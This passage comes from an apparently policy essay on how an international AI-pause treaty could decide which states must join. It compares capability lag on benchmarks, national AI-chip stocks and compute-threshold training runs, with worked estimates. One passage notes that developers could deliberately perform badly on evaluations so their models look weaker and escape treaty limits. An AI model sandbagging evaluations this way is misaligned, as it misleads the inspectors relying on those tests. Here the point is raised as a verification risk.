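| UAE | Falcon-180B, September 2023 | 111.7 | At most 42 | Unknown for current models |
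| Japan | None in Epoch's data | No score | At most 42 | Probably longer than South Korea's |
| Canada | None in Epoch's data | No score | At most 42 | Probably longer than South Korea's |

France is the clearest case. In the September data, its best model, Mistral Medium 3.5, is 20 points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. At 14 points a year, that is a lag of 17 months, as in the earlier example. The lag can also be measured from the date a leading model first reached Mistral's score. OpenAI's o1 did so in December 2024, which gives 20 months. But o1 is ahead of Mistral by less than a fifth of a point, far inside the margin of error. The first leader to score more than one point above Mistral appeared in March 2025, which again gives 17 months. The uncertainty in Mistral's score could move this estimate by more than two months in either direction.

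South Korea's range is inferred from its rank. Its best model was behind China's but ahead of any French one, so its lag should fall between theirs, provided that Epoch and Artificial Analysis would rank the models in the same order. Money Today also cites an American model with 63 points, but converting the 16-point gap into months would require knowing how fast the leader's score rose on the same version of the index.

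Scores from different versions of the tests cannot be compared. Motif 3 scored 47 points in August and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 in November, but the tests had changed in between, so the equal scores don't show that the models are equally capable. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* now charts countries over time on a separate Progress Index, which uses the same kind of exam statistics as CAISI. A treaty could more easily use such a scale, as long as evaluators tested every relevant country's models.

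The UAE's figure is a poor measure of how far behind the country is today, because it is based on Falcon-180B, a three-year-old model. The leader passed that model's score by March 2023 at the latest, which would put the UAE more than three years behind. If a treaty counted only tested models, a state could stay off the list by not submitting any for testing.

Evaluators also have to decide which country a model belongs to. Epoch labels Google DeepMind's models as both American and British in one dataset and as American only in a later one, which changes the UK's measured lag without any change in the technology.

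### From a lag to a cut-off

Suppose the leader was improving by *g* points a month when it stopped. A state *L* months behind is then *gL* points below the frontier. If it continues at a fraction *s* of the leader's old pace, it gains *sg* points a month and arrives after

*gL* ÷ *sg* = *L*/*s* months.

The state can defeat a pause of *P* months if *L*/*s* is less than *P*. For a state 24 months behind:

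| Pace after the leader stops | Time to reach the frontier | One-year pause | Ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's old pace (*s* = 1) | 24 months | Does not arrive | Arrives with eight years left |
| Half the old pace (*s* = 0.5) | 48 months | Does not arrive | Arrives with six years left |

The cut-off for membership is therefore a lag of *L* = *sP*, where *P* is the length of the pause and *s* is outsiders' speed as a fraction of their old pace. For a one-year pause, the cut-off is 12 months if outsiders keep their old pace and six months if they slow to half. China must join under the 12-month cut-off and is a borderline case under the six-month one, while France can stay out under both. For a ten-year pause, the cut-off is ten years or five. GPT-4 was less than four years old in late 2026, so even a state that had only just matched it would have to join.

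By the same formula, the slowest pace at which an outsider still defeats the agreement is *L*/*P* times the leader's old pace. A state 24 months behind needs only a fifth of that old pace to catch up during a ten-year pause, and a tenth during a twenty-year one. Over the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind, a state's starting position hardly matters, and membership depends almost entirely on which states could keep making progress on their own.

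Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has applied the simplest case, with *s* = 1. He argues that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, quotes this argument in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the obstacle is largely psychological, because officials who fear losing a race discount benchmarks that show them ahead. If she is right, a cut-off in months could help to choose the members but would not reassure a government that distrusts the measurement.

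A state that reaches the old frontier may still need more time to build a dangerous system. If the leader would have needed another *d* months at its old pace, an outsider needs (*L* + *d*)/*s* months in total. With *d* = 24, a state six months behind that keeps up the old pace would take 30 months, so a one-year pause would end well before it got there. But it would overtake the parties after six months, and they might then abandon the pause. Drafters should probably use *L*/*s* for states whose lead the parties could not tolerate and the longer figure for everyone else. Nobody knows *d*, which is a reason not to rely on it much.

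In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought a Chinese company might need six months to catch up if the United States alone paused. Epoch's scores allow a rough check of that forecast. Gemini 3 Pro led in mid-November 2025 with 153.06 points, and the first Chinese model to pass it was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, six months later, on 19 May 2026. The lag behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which took the lead in December, was seven months. The forecast has held up well, but this test favours it because American developers did not pause and Chinese developers could keep learning from the newer American models.

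One estimate is that after a joint halt, without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would take a couple of years to catch up. Mistral's score rose from 135.3 in May 2025 to 142.5 in April 2026, or about 7.4 points a year, roughly half the leader's pace. If that continued, Mistral would match Gemini 3 Pro around October 2027, 23 months after Gemini 3 Pro's release. At the leader's pace, the lag would be only 14 months, and a Korean company might catch up sooner than Mistral. The estimate of a couple of years therefore looks reasonable, although Mistral's pace is calculated from only two models, whose scores have wide margins of error.

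### Where the measured lag misleads

Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, which makes a laggard look closer to the leader than it is. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the leader by two months on the tests DeepSeek chose and by eight on CAISI's, which shows how large the effect can be. Epoch AI notes that models anyone can download tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune harder to the public ones. Governments can add to the incentive to tune. South Korea used Artificial Analysis's results to help decide which companies to support under its national AI programme, so Motif and Upstage had a reason to do well on the index that ranks their country third.

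Private tests would remove much of this error if an inspectorate ran them. CAISI could not be that inspectorate under a treaty, because China would be very unlikely to accept even a careful estimate by an American agency of how far China lags. A six-month error also matters less in a longer pause. It could decide whether a state has to join a one-year pause, but not a ten-year pause with a cut-off of five years or more. A treaty would also give a government that wanted to escape the limits a reason to make its models look weak, and its developers could deliberately do badly on the tests.

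A country's best model may also be unknown to outsiders. Epoch notes that the leading American laboratories do not always release their most capable systems, for safety or commercial reasons. If the leader's hidden model is better than its public one, other states are further behind than benchmark scores show, and the treaty binds a few more states than it needs to. A hidden model in a lagging state is more dangerous, since the treaty could leave out a state it should bind. Commercial developers seldom hide a good model for long because they want customers, but a military programme might. Benchmarks cannot detect such a programme, so drafters would need other evidence, such as how many chips the state has.

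The most serious difficulty is that states behind the frontier build on other people's work. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it up, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Epoch found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or six under a stricter definition of catching up. The average gap of eight points equals about seven months if models improve by 14 points a year. Any state with enough chips to run the best open-weight models is, in a sense, only four to seven months behind the frontier, even if it has never trained a model. Counting open-weight models would cut France's lag from 17 months to seven or fewer, and most of the differences between countries would disappear.

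However, a state can download a good model without being able to improve it. The download reduces *L* but may do little to raise *s*. A state that starts six months behind with a downloaded model and advances at a tenth of the old pace needs 60 months to reach the frontier. Mistral, starting 17 months behind and advancing at about half the old pace, needs about 33. Only the state with its own developers could defeat a three-year pause, but both could defeat a ten-year one.

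A restraint agreement would also cut off much of this help. Nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights, so an agreement that bound China and banned the publication of models near the frontier would end most of the supply of new open-weight models. Copies already downloaded would remain available. Drafters should therefore base *L* on the best model a state can obtain on the day the limits begin, and *s* on what its developers could do without obtaining any newer models.

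Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a better one. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three American agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. Several of China's leading laboratories deny that their progress depends on it. If the agencies are right, part of China's speed comes from American models. After an American halt, Chinese developers could use distillation to approach the level of the best American models, but would have nothing better to copy once they reached it. An agreement that closed off access to those models would slow them sooner.

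The autumn's events give a first indication of how much such cut-offs matter. The American laboratories made their models harder to distil while Washington tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai reportedly postponed releases because it could not get enough advanced chips. The lag may have grown to nine months, but the change is too recent and uncertain to tell how much is due to the lost outputs and how much to the lost chips. Benchmark scores would not have revealed either dependence in advance, but other governments can at least try to count a state's chips.

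## How many AI chips are in a state's territory

A state's compute stock is the AI chips installed in its territory. It includes chips that foreign companies own or rent there, because those could also be used for a forbidden training run. A treaty might, for example, require every state with at least 30,000 H100-equivalents to join. Unlike a test based on benchmark scores, this one would include a state that has never trained a notable model but has enough chips to start.

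### From chips to training runs

Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, an H100 running at the usual 40% of its 989 trillion operations a second performs

989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Dividing the size of a run by this number gives the number of chips it needs. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow, takes about 290 H100s for 100 days. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 2,900, and one of 10²⁶ takes about 29,000. Doubling the time halves the number of chips needed.

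The table applies the same arithmetic to three possible cut-offs for membership. The last column uses Stanford HAI's world totals of 17.1 million H100-equivalents and 29.6 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity. That is about 1.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including cooling and other equipment.

| Compute stock | Largest run in 100 days | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
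| 3,000 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 days | 5 megawatts |
| 30,000 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 day | 50 megawatts |
| 150,000 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 hours | 260 megawatts |

These best cases assume that all the chips work on one run, that it succeeds the first time, and that nobody needs the chips for anything else. In practice, developers use a lot of computing on experiments to decide how to set up the final run, and some large runs fail and have to start again.

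Most chips are also busy serving users. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in spring 2026 that China needed about 431,000 H100-equivalents to run services such as chatbots, recommendation systems and surveillance, and only about 128,000 for training. But a government could switch off some of those services to train a large model, so a treaty should count the chips that run them too.

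Networking matters more because chips constantly exchange results during training. Dividing 3,000 chips among thirty companies means they cannot simply act as one cluster, but this obstacle is shrinking. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect better methods of distributed training to let several sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, carry out a large run together. A treaty should therefore count all the chips in a territory, not only those at big sites.

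Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips into H100s by comparing how many 8-bit operations they can perform per second, so Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. This unit is crude because it ignores memory and the links between chips. Epoch now has a second index that includes both. On that index, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200 for running AI agents, according to the Russian report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Its advantage in raw operations is much smaller. The second index isn't obviously better for a treaty, because it measures how well chips run a finished model, and a GB300 achieved only about half its predicted speed when tested on Kimi K3.

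### How analysts count the chips

Nobody keeps a register of the world's AI chips. Epoch estimates sales from the designers' revenue, chip prices and media reports. The estimates could typically be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. They are most reliable for Nvidia, which discloses more than its competitors, and least reliable for Amazon.

Sales figures don't show where the chips went, so Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. It estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

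Customs records are only as accurate as shippers' declarations. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the $3.2 billion difference all went on AI servers, it would buy about 100,000 H100s at the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each.

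Analysts can also look for data centres. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* lists more than 500 sites, found through news reports, press releases and what developers disclose about training. The list covered only an estimated 10–20% of world capacity in March 2025, and Epoch has since replaced it with a database that uses satellite images. From the cooling equipment visible on a large site, analysts can roughly estimate how much power the site can use, and hence how many chips it could hold. But they can't tell from this how good the chips are. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* reports, from Epoch's customs data, that China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10% of their computing capacity.

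Even an accurate count of deliveries can mislead, because some delivered chips may not be installed yet. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026, waiting to be shipped to mainland China. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so these chips would be one of the largest compute stocks in the world if installed. A treaty that counted only installed chips would miss all of them, so drafters would do better to count every chip in the territory.

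Counting planned clusters makes a state's total too high. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* gives the United States 39.7 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the world total that Stanford HAI reports. The ranking uses Epoch's list of clusters, which includes planned ones, and seems to have added these to the chips already running.

### The stock in each territory

The United States had about 12 million H100-equivalents on its territory around the end of 2025, assuming that roughly 70% of Stanford's world total was there. That stock has grown since, and the United States received 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026.

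China's total is harder to estimate. In April 2026 ChinaTalk added up legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and chips rented abroad, and got 2.8 million. The estimate based on users' needs gave the same number, although its author had not seen ChinaTalk's. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second estimate assumes that 20% of China's chips are working at any given moment. Its author thought anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which would give between 1.9 and 5.6 million.

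ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that by October the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's total at 4.6 million AI chips. Chinese companies rented about a million of these abroad, which leaves about 3.6 million on Chinese territory.

Three-quarters of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia, according to the institute's figures in iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). That is roughly 750,000 H100-equivalents for Chinese customers alone, in a region that rarely comes up in discussions of who leads in AI. McGuire, the former National Security Council official, points out in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia are among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies.

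For Europe and Japan, the most useful source is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025), a memo, co-written by several Oxford researchers, proposing that mid-sized powers develop advanced AI together. It estimates that in October 2025 there were 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China, and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined. These numbers are far too low, since they add up to about a twelfth of the world total. They evidently include only known clusters.

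The ratios between the countries' figures may still be informative. In the memo's figures, the six countries have 7.3% as many chips as the United States. If known clusters are the same fraction of the total everywhere, the six had around 880,000 at the end of 2025, or an average of almost 150,000 each. That is probably too high, because operators of publicly funded supercomputers disclose their chips more readily than companies do, and such supercomputers make up more of the stock in Europe and Japan. The memo also lists the EU as having about 5% of world capacity, which would be 850,000 H100-equivalents.

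Counting the chips in individual machines gives a firmer minimum. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer has 24,000 chips, all of the H100's generation. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 of the same kind, and Japan's ABCI 3.0 has 6,128 H200s. South Korea's government ordered about 13,000 Nvidia chips in 2025, equivalent to roughly 26,000 H100s. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the United Arab Emirates and American licences to ship the equivalent of another 60,400. The A100 is the H100's predecessor and about a third as fast, so the two amounts together are equivalent to about 26,000 H100s. They count as Emirati under this test, although an American company controls them.

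Announced plans are much larger. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists sites totalling 5 gigawatts in the Emirates, 4 in South Korea and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia. At the 2025 world average, a gigawatt supports about 580,000 H100-equivalents, and newer chips would do more computing with the same power.

| Territory | Installed, in H100-equivalents | Announced or forecast | Highest cut-off passed |
|---|---|---|---|
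| United States | About 12 million (end of 2025) | Over $100 billion a year for OpenAI's Stargate project alone | 150,000 |
| China | About 3.6 million (October 2026) | About 6 million by the end of 2027 | 150,000 |
| EU | Up to 850,000 (end of 2025) | Five sites with over 100,000 chips each by 2027 | 150,000, if counted as one |
| Southeast Asia | At least 750,000 (2026) | Several sites of hundreds of megawatts in Malaysia | 150,000 for the region, probably also for Malaysia |
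| UK | At least 5,400, perhaps over 100,000 | 120,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, worth about 300,000 H100s | Probably 30,000 |
| Japan | At least 6,100, perhaps over 100,000 | Several sites of hundreds of megawatts | Probably 30,000 |
| South Korea | At least 26,000, once the 2025 order is installed | 4 gigawatts, or 2.3 million | Probably 30,000 |
| UAE | At least 7,000 (2025) | 5 gigawatts, or 2.9 million | 3,000, probably also 30,000 |
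| Saudi Arabia | Poorly documented | 3.5 gigawatts, or 2 million | Probably 3,000 |

At 3,000, the test hardly distinguishes between states. Every territory in the table passes or probably passes, and so would many other countries with a national supercomputer or a few commercial data centres. If all of them had to ratify, the agreement would have the same problem as the test-ban treaty's list of 44.

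A cut-off of 30,000 chips includes most of the countries in the table, though several of them only probably pass. At 150,000, only the United States, China, the EU and probably Malaysia pass. The UK and Japan may be close to that line, and the estimates could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, so a state estimated to have 150,000 chips could have anywhere from 100,000 to 225,000. Whether an EU member such as Germany passes may depend on whether the treaty counts it separately.

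Counting each state's chips separately also misses what states could do together. Abecassis and colleagues want mid-sized powers to pool their chips because none of them could afford a frontier programme alone. Three countries with 60,000 H100-equivalents each would all fall below a cut-off of 150,000, but a joint laboratory with access to all their chips would exceed it.

### How quickly the answer changes

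World capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to mid-2026. A state that grew at that rate would go from 30,000 to 150,000 H100-equivalents in about 20 months. A single large project can add chips much faster. The record for building a frontier data centre is about four months, and the fastest planned build for a gigawatt site is 12 months, according to Finke. A state with almost no chips could therefore pass all three cut-offs within a year of starting construction.

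Finke uses these times to work out how quickly parties should be able to leave a restraint agreement. In his scenario, an outsider that used to be far behind has obtained enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and is starting to build the data centre. He recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, so that the parties could resume development before the outsider was ready. The same reasoning suggests that inspectors should update their chip counts at least every four months.

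Both figures come from the fastest builders, who have experienced contractors, a supply of chips and enough electricity. A newcomer would probably take longer, but might not need such a large data centre. Finke notes that construction times could fall if the agreement restricts smaller data centres. The 290 chips for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP need only half a megawatt. Many existing buildings could supply that, so the main delay would be obtaining the chips.

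Chip supplies can also stop suddenly. On 19 November 2026 the United States began to require licences for advanced AI chips shipped to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries (The Rakyat Post, *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*, 2026). Data centres announced there may stay empty for some time, which is another reason to leave planned data centres out of a count of a state's chips.

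### Hard to hide in large numbers

The best argument for this test is that chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, and a developer can't lower the count by doing badly on a benchmark. Scher and Thiergart recommend following the chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because a covert site may be difficult to find once the chips have left.

A rack found in Shanghai in November 2026 contained 72 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that assembled the rack, traced the serial numbers to a customer in Malaysia that had received it legally in late 2025. The company had the necessary export permits and an agreement that barred resale to restricted destinations. Nobody stopped the rack from reaching China, but its origin was easy to establish once someone had found it.

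A GB300 does about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, so the rack was equivalent to roughly 180 H100s. It could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over five months, and two racks could do it in under three. So under the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, a state could break the agreement with equipment that fits in a small room. Hiding 30,000 chips would be much harder, since they need some 50 megawatts. Whether chips are hard to hide therefore depends on how low the agreement sets its limit.

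Large numbers of chips can still go missing in small batches. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total. It made one estimate from reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and another from evidence of sales inside China, and the two overlapped. The range is wider than the entire stock of most countries in the table. This uncertainty doesn't affect whether China must join, but a similar error could determine whether a smaller state must.

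Governments may not know how many AI chips are on their own territory either. Malaysia's trade minister responded to the Shanghai case by asking Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers. A month earlier, Malaysian authorities had intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers that the shipper had falsely declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). A treaty could require companies to register their chips, which would make the count far more accurate than today's estimates. The new US rule is a step in that direction. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, exporters need a licence to supply any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s, and a data centre that refuses to identify its customers comes under suspicion.

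### Capacity without intent or skill

A count of chips shows what a state could do if it had the people and the intent. Most AI chips do not belong to a frontier project. Epoch AI found that the leading laboratories use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, and much of the rest serves ordinary business customers. But intent can change quickly and the agreement might last for decades, so it would be unwise to exclude a state with a large stock of chips because its current government has no interest in frontier AI.

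A better reason to doubt the test is that it doesn't measure skill. Meta had plenty of chips and data but struggled to reach the frontier, which Abecassis and colleagues attribute partly to a shortage of leading researchers. The United States has about 16 times as much computing power as China, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The customs data imply a ratio closer to seven to one, but even that is much larger than the gap between the models would suggest. Chinese developers have got more out of each chip, and have probably also gained from distilling American models.

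The number of AI chips in a state outside the agreement helps set an upper limit on how fast it could advance after the leaders stopped. A state with 100 H100-equivalents would need about ten months for a single training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, and could do little else with them in the meantime. It could hardly threaten an agreement by itself unless it obtained more chips or found much more efficient methods. A state with 500,000 might be dangerous, or it might only be renting out data center space.

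The test is therefore better at identifying which states should be bound by the agreement than which states must ratify it before it takes effect. Malaysia, like Iceland, should accept the limits, but it would be strange to let its parliament delay the whole agreement when Britain's could not, since Britain may have fewer chips but has far more experience of frontier research. A record of the models each country has trained might distinguish the two cases, which a chip count cannot do.

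## Whether a state has trained a model above a compute threshold

Under this test, a state counts as a frontier state once an entity in its jurisdiction (a company, a university or the government itself) has completed a training run above X FLOP. This would distinguish Malaysia from France, for example. Malaysia has many AI chips but no known model above 10²⁴ FLOP, while the French company Mistral AI has probably trained one with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Britain is harder to classify because its strongest candidate is Google DeepMind, a London laboratory with an American parent company.

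A membership test determines whether a state must join the agreement, based on what the state has already done. It is easy to confuse with a limit on training runs because both are expressed in FLOP. The limit restricts what members may do after they join, whichever test made them members. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, each party must obey the limit and enforce it on everyone in its jurisdiction, so Iceland would be bound by the same limit as the United States.

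The membership threshold need not equal the treaty's limit on training runs, but a gap between them creates a loophole. Suppose a treaty bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but requires a state to join only once it has trained a model above 10²⁵. A state outside the treaty could train models with nine times as much compute as members are allowed to use and still not count as a frontier state.

### Thresholds designed for other jobs

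The compute thresholds in current law apply to companies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must test the model for dangers and report serious incidents, unless it persuades the European Commission that the presumption is wrong. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has revoked, used the same figure for its reporting rules.

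Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals for international agreements in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found that most set lower thresholds. Miotti and Wasil suggest 10²¹ FLOP, Bilge 10²³, Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. Some proposals add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory may train models. Bilge would also ban training runs above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP outright.

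| Threshold | Where it appears | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Scher and colleagues' draft | Inspectors must approve the run before it starts |
| 10²³ FLOP | The same draft, for further training of an existing model | Ban |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | The same draft, for any run | Ban |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Extra testing and incident reporting |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | Publication of safety information and incident reporting |

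Scher and colleagues chose low compute thresholds because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it produces something dangerous. Their ban would have covered several models that were near the frontier in 2025. They estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

None of these figures was meant for choosing states. If the EU's threshold is too low, a company does some unnecessary testing, but a membership threshold that is too low produces inclusion errors. The MIRI team's monitoring level would be far too low for a membership test. A training run ten times larger, at 10²³ FLOP, can cost as little as a few hundred thousand dollars, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), so almost any government could afford to qualify.

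### Which states have crossed each line

Analysts usually have to estimate the size of a run. For most language models they use the formula

C ≈ 6*ND*,

where *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. Falcon-180B, from the United Arab Emirates, has 180 billion parameters and trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 1.8 × 10¹¹ × 3.5 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its developers' own figure is almost the same.

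Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* applies this and other methods to models released up to March 2025. Its estimates give the following list.

| State | Model that qualifies it | Estimated FLOP | Highest line crossed | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | Size of the cluster, training time and company statements |
| China | GLM-4-Plus (2024) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
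| France | Mistral Large 2 (2024) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | Likely cluster and benchmark scores |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco Metabrain (2024) | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵, barely | One trade-press report |
| UAE | Falcon-180B (2023) | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | Developer's figure |
| South Korea | EXAONE 3.5 32B (2024) | 1.25 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | Developer's figure |
| Japan | PLaMo-100B (2024) | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | Formula, unverified |
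| UK | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (2023), if it counts as British | 5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ or none | Benchmark scores and guesses about hardware |

By that count, one state has trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, four have trained one above 10²⁵, and seven have trained one above 10²⁴. Britain may also belong in the last two groups. The table lists no Indian or Russian model above 10²⁴.

Only the United States passes at 10²⁶. A separate list by Epoch AI, which runs to about mid-2025, adds a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which is also American. China therefore fails this version of the test on the published record, although any restraint agreement would need China as a member. It has the hardware, since about 29,000 of its 3.6 million H100-equivalents could finish such a run in 100 days, and it may well have completed one since. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*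 (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ worldwide by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. But there are no published training figures for the closed models of 2026, so nobody outside the laboratories can say which of them exceeded the threshold.

The estimates for the other states are often too rough to show whether a state has passed a threshold. Epoch AI labels an estimate "Confident" if it should be right to within a factor of 3, "Likely" for a factor of 10 and "Speculative" for a factor of 30. Its estimate for Mistral Large 2 is "Likely", so the true figure could be from 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁶. France passes a threshold of 10²⁴ even at the bottom of that range, but might not pass one of 10²⁵. When Epoch AI checked estimates from benchmark scores against models of known size, they were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. No Chinese estimate is far enough above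 10²⁵ to rule out a true figure below it, but the estimates are unlikely to all be too high.

Saudi Arabia's place has the weakest support, a news report that the oil company Aramco had trained a model with 250 billion parameters on "seven trillion data points". If those were tokens, the formula gives 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 5% above the threshold, but the calculation is meaningless if they were something else, such as sensor readings. A treaty that used these data with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would require Saudi Arabia to join but would leave out South Korea, which had the best models outside the United States and China in August 2026.

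Britain's result, like its capability lag, depends on which country gets the credit for Google DeepMind's models. Our World in Data assigns each model to the location of its primary organisation, while Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, divides a multinational model's FLOP equally among its countries. Half of Gemini 1.0 Ultra's estimated training compute would put Britain above 10²⁵ FLOP, but if the United States gets all the credit because Google is headquartered there, Britain has no model above 10²⁴ FLOP.

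### A fixed line means less every year

Suppose that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *r* each year. A capability that takes *C* FLOP now would take *C*/*r*ᵗ FLOP after *t* years, so one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²⁵/*r*ᵗ.

| Years from now | Threefold fall each year | Sixfold fall each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
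| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

At the threefold rate, a state could match today's 10²⁵ model in two years with a run of about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below a membership line at 10²⁵. At the sixfold rate, the run would also fall below a line at 10²⁴. After five years, a dozen H100s could complete the run in 100 days at the threefold rate, and a single H100 could complete it in less than six weeks at the sixfold rate. Extrapolating five years ahead is doubtful, especially if an agreement also restricts research on algorithms, but many treaties take more than two years to enter into force.

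Estimates of the annual fall in compute requirements vary widely, as two comparisons from the notes in *Compute-intensive models* show. In March 2024 the American company Inflection AI claimed that Inflection-2.5 had reached 94% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of the training compute. GPT-4 was a year old, which suggests that the requirement fell by a factor of about 2.5 in a year. In June 2024 DeepSeek claimed that its Coder-V2 was comparable to GPT-4 Turbo on programming tasks. Training Coder-V2 took about a seventeenth of the compute estimated for GPT-4 Turbo, which had come out seven months earlier. At that pace, the requirement would fall a hundredfold in a year.

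The second figure is hardly credible as a general rate. A model that specialises in programming can match a general model at programming without matching it elsewhere, and the company chose the comparison. The result also depends on how efficient the older model was, because overtaking an inefficient model looks like rapid progress. The older model's training compute is also uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If an analyst compares GPT-4 with a model from two years later and finds a threefold annual fall in the compute needed, the uncertainty in that interval alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about twofold to more than fourfold.

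Researchers disagree partly about what to measure. Studies of how well models predict text miss improvements from later training, such as on reasoning problems. Studies of benchmark scores include those improvements, but may count gains from using more computation on each answer as algorithmic progress. Some techniques also help large training runs much more than small ones, so a rate measured on small models may not apply at the frontier.

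Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.6 a year, and Epoch AI points out that regulators must either raise a fixed threshold or cope with a rapidly growing number of models above it. Many treaty proposals, by contrast, anticipate lowering their thresholds because the same capability will need less compute. The threshold has to rise if membership is meant for the states at the frontier, but fall if it is meant for every state that could build something as dangerous as a particular model. Once the agreement takes effect and its members stop their largest runs, the reason to raise the threshold mostly disappears, so drafters should plan to lower it over time.

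### Runs that are hard to count

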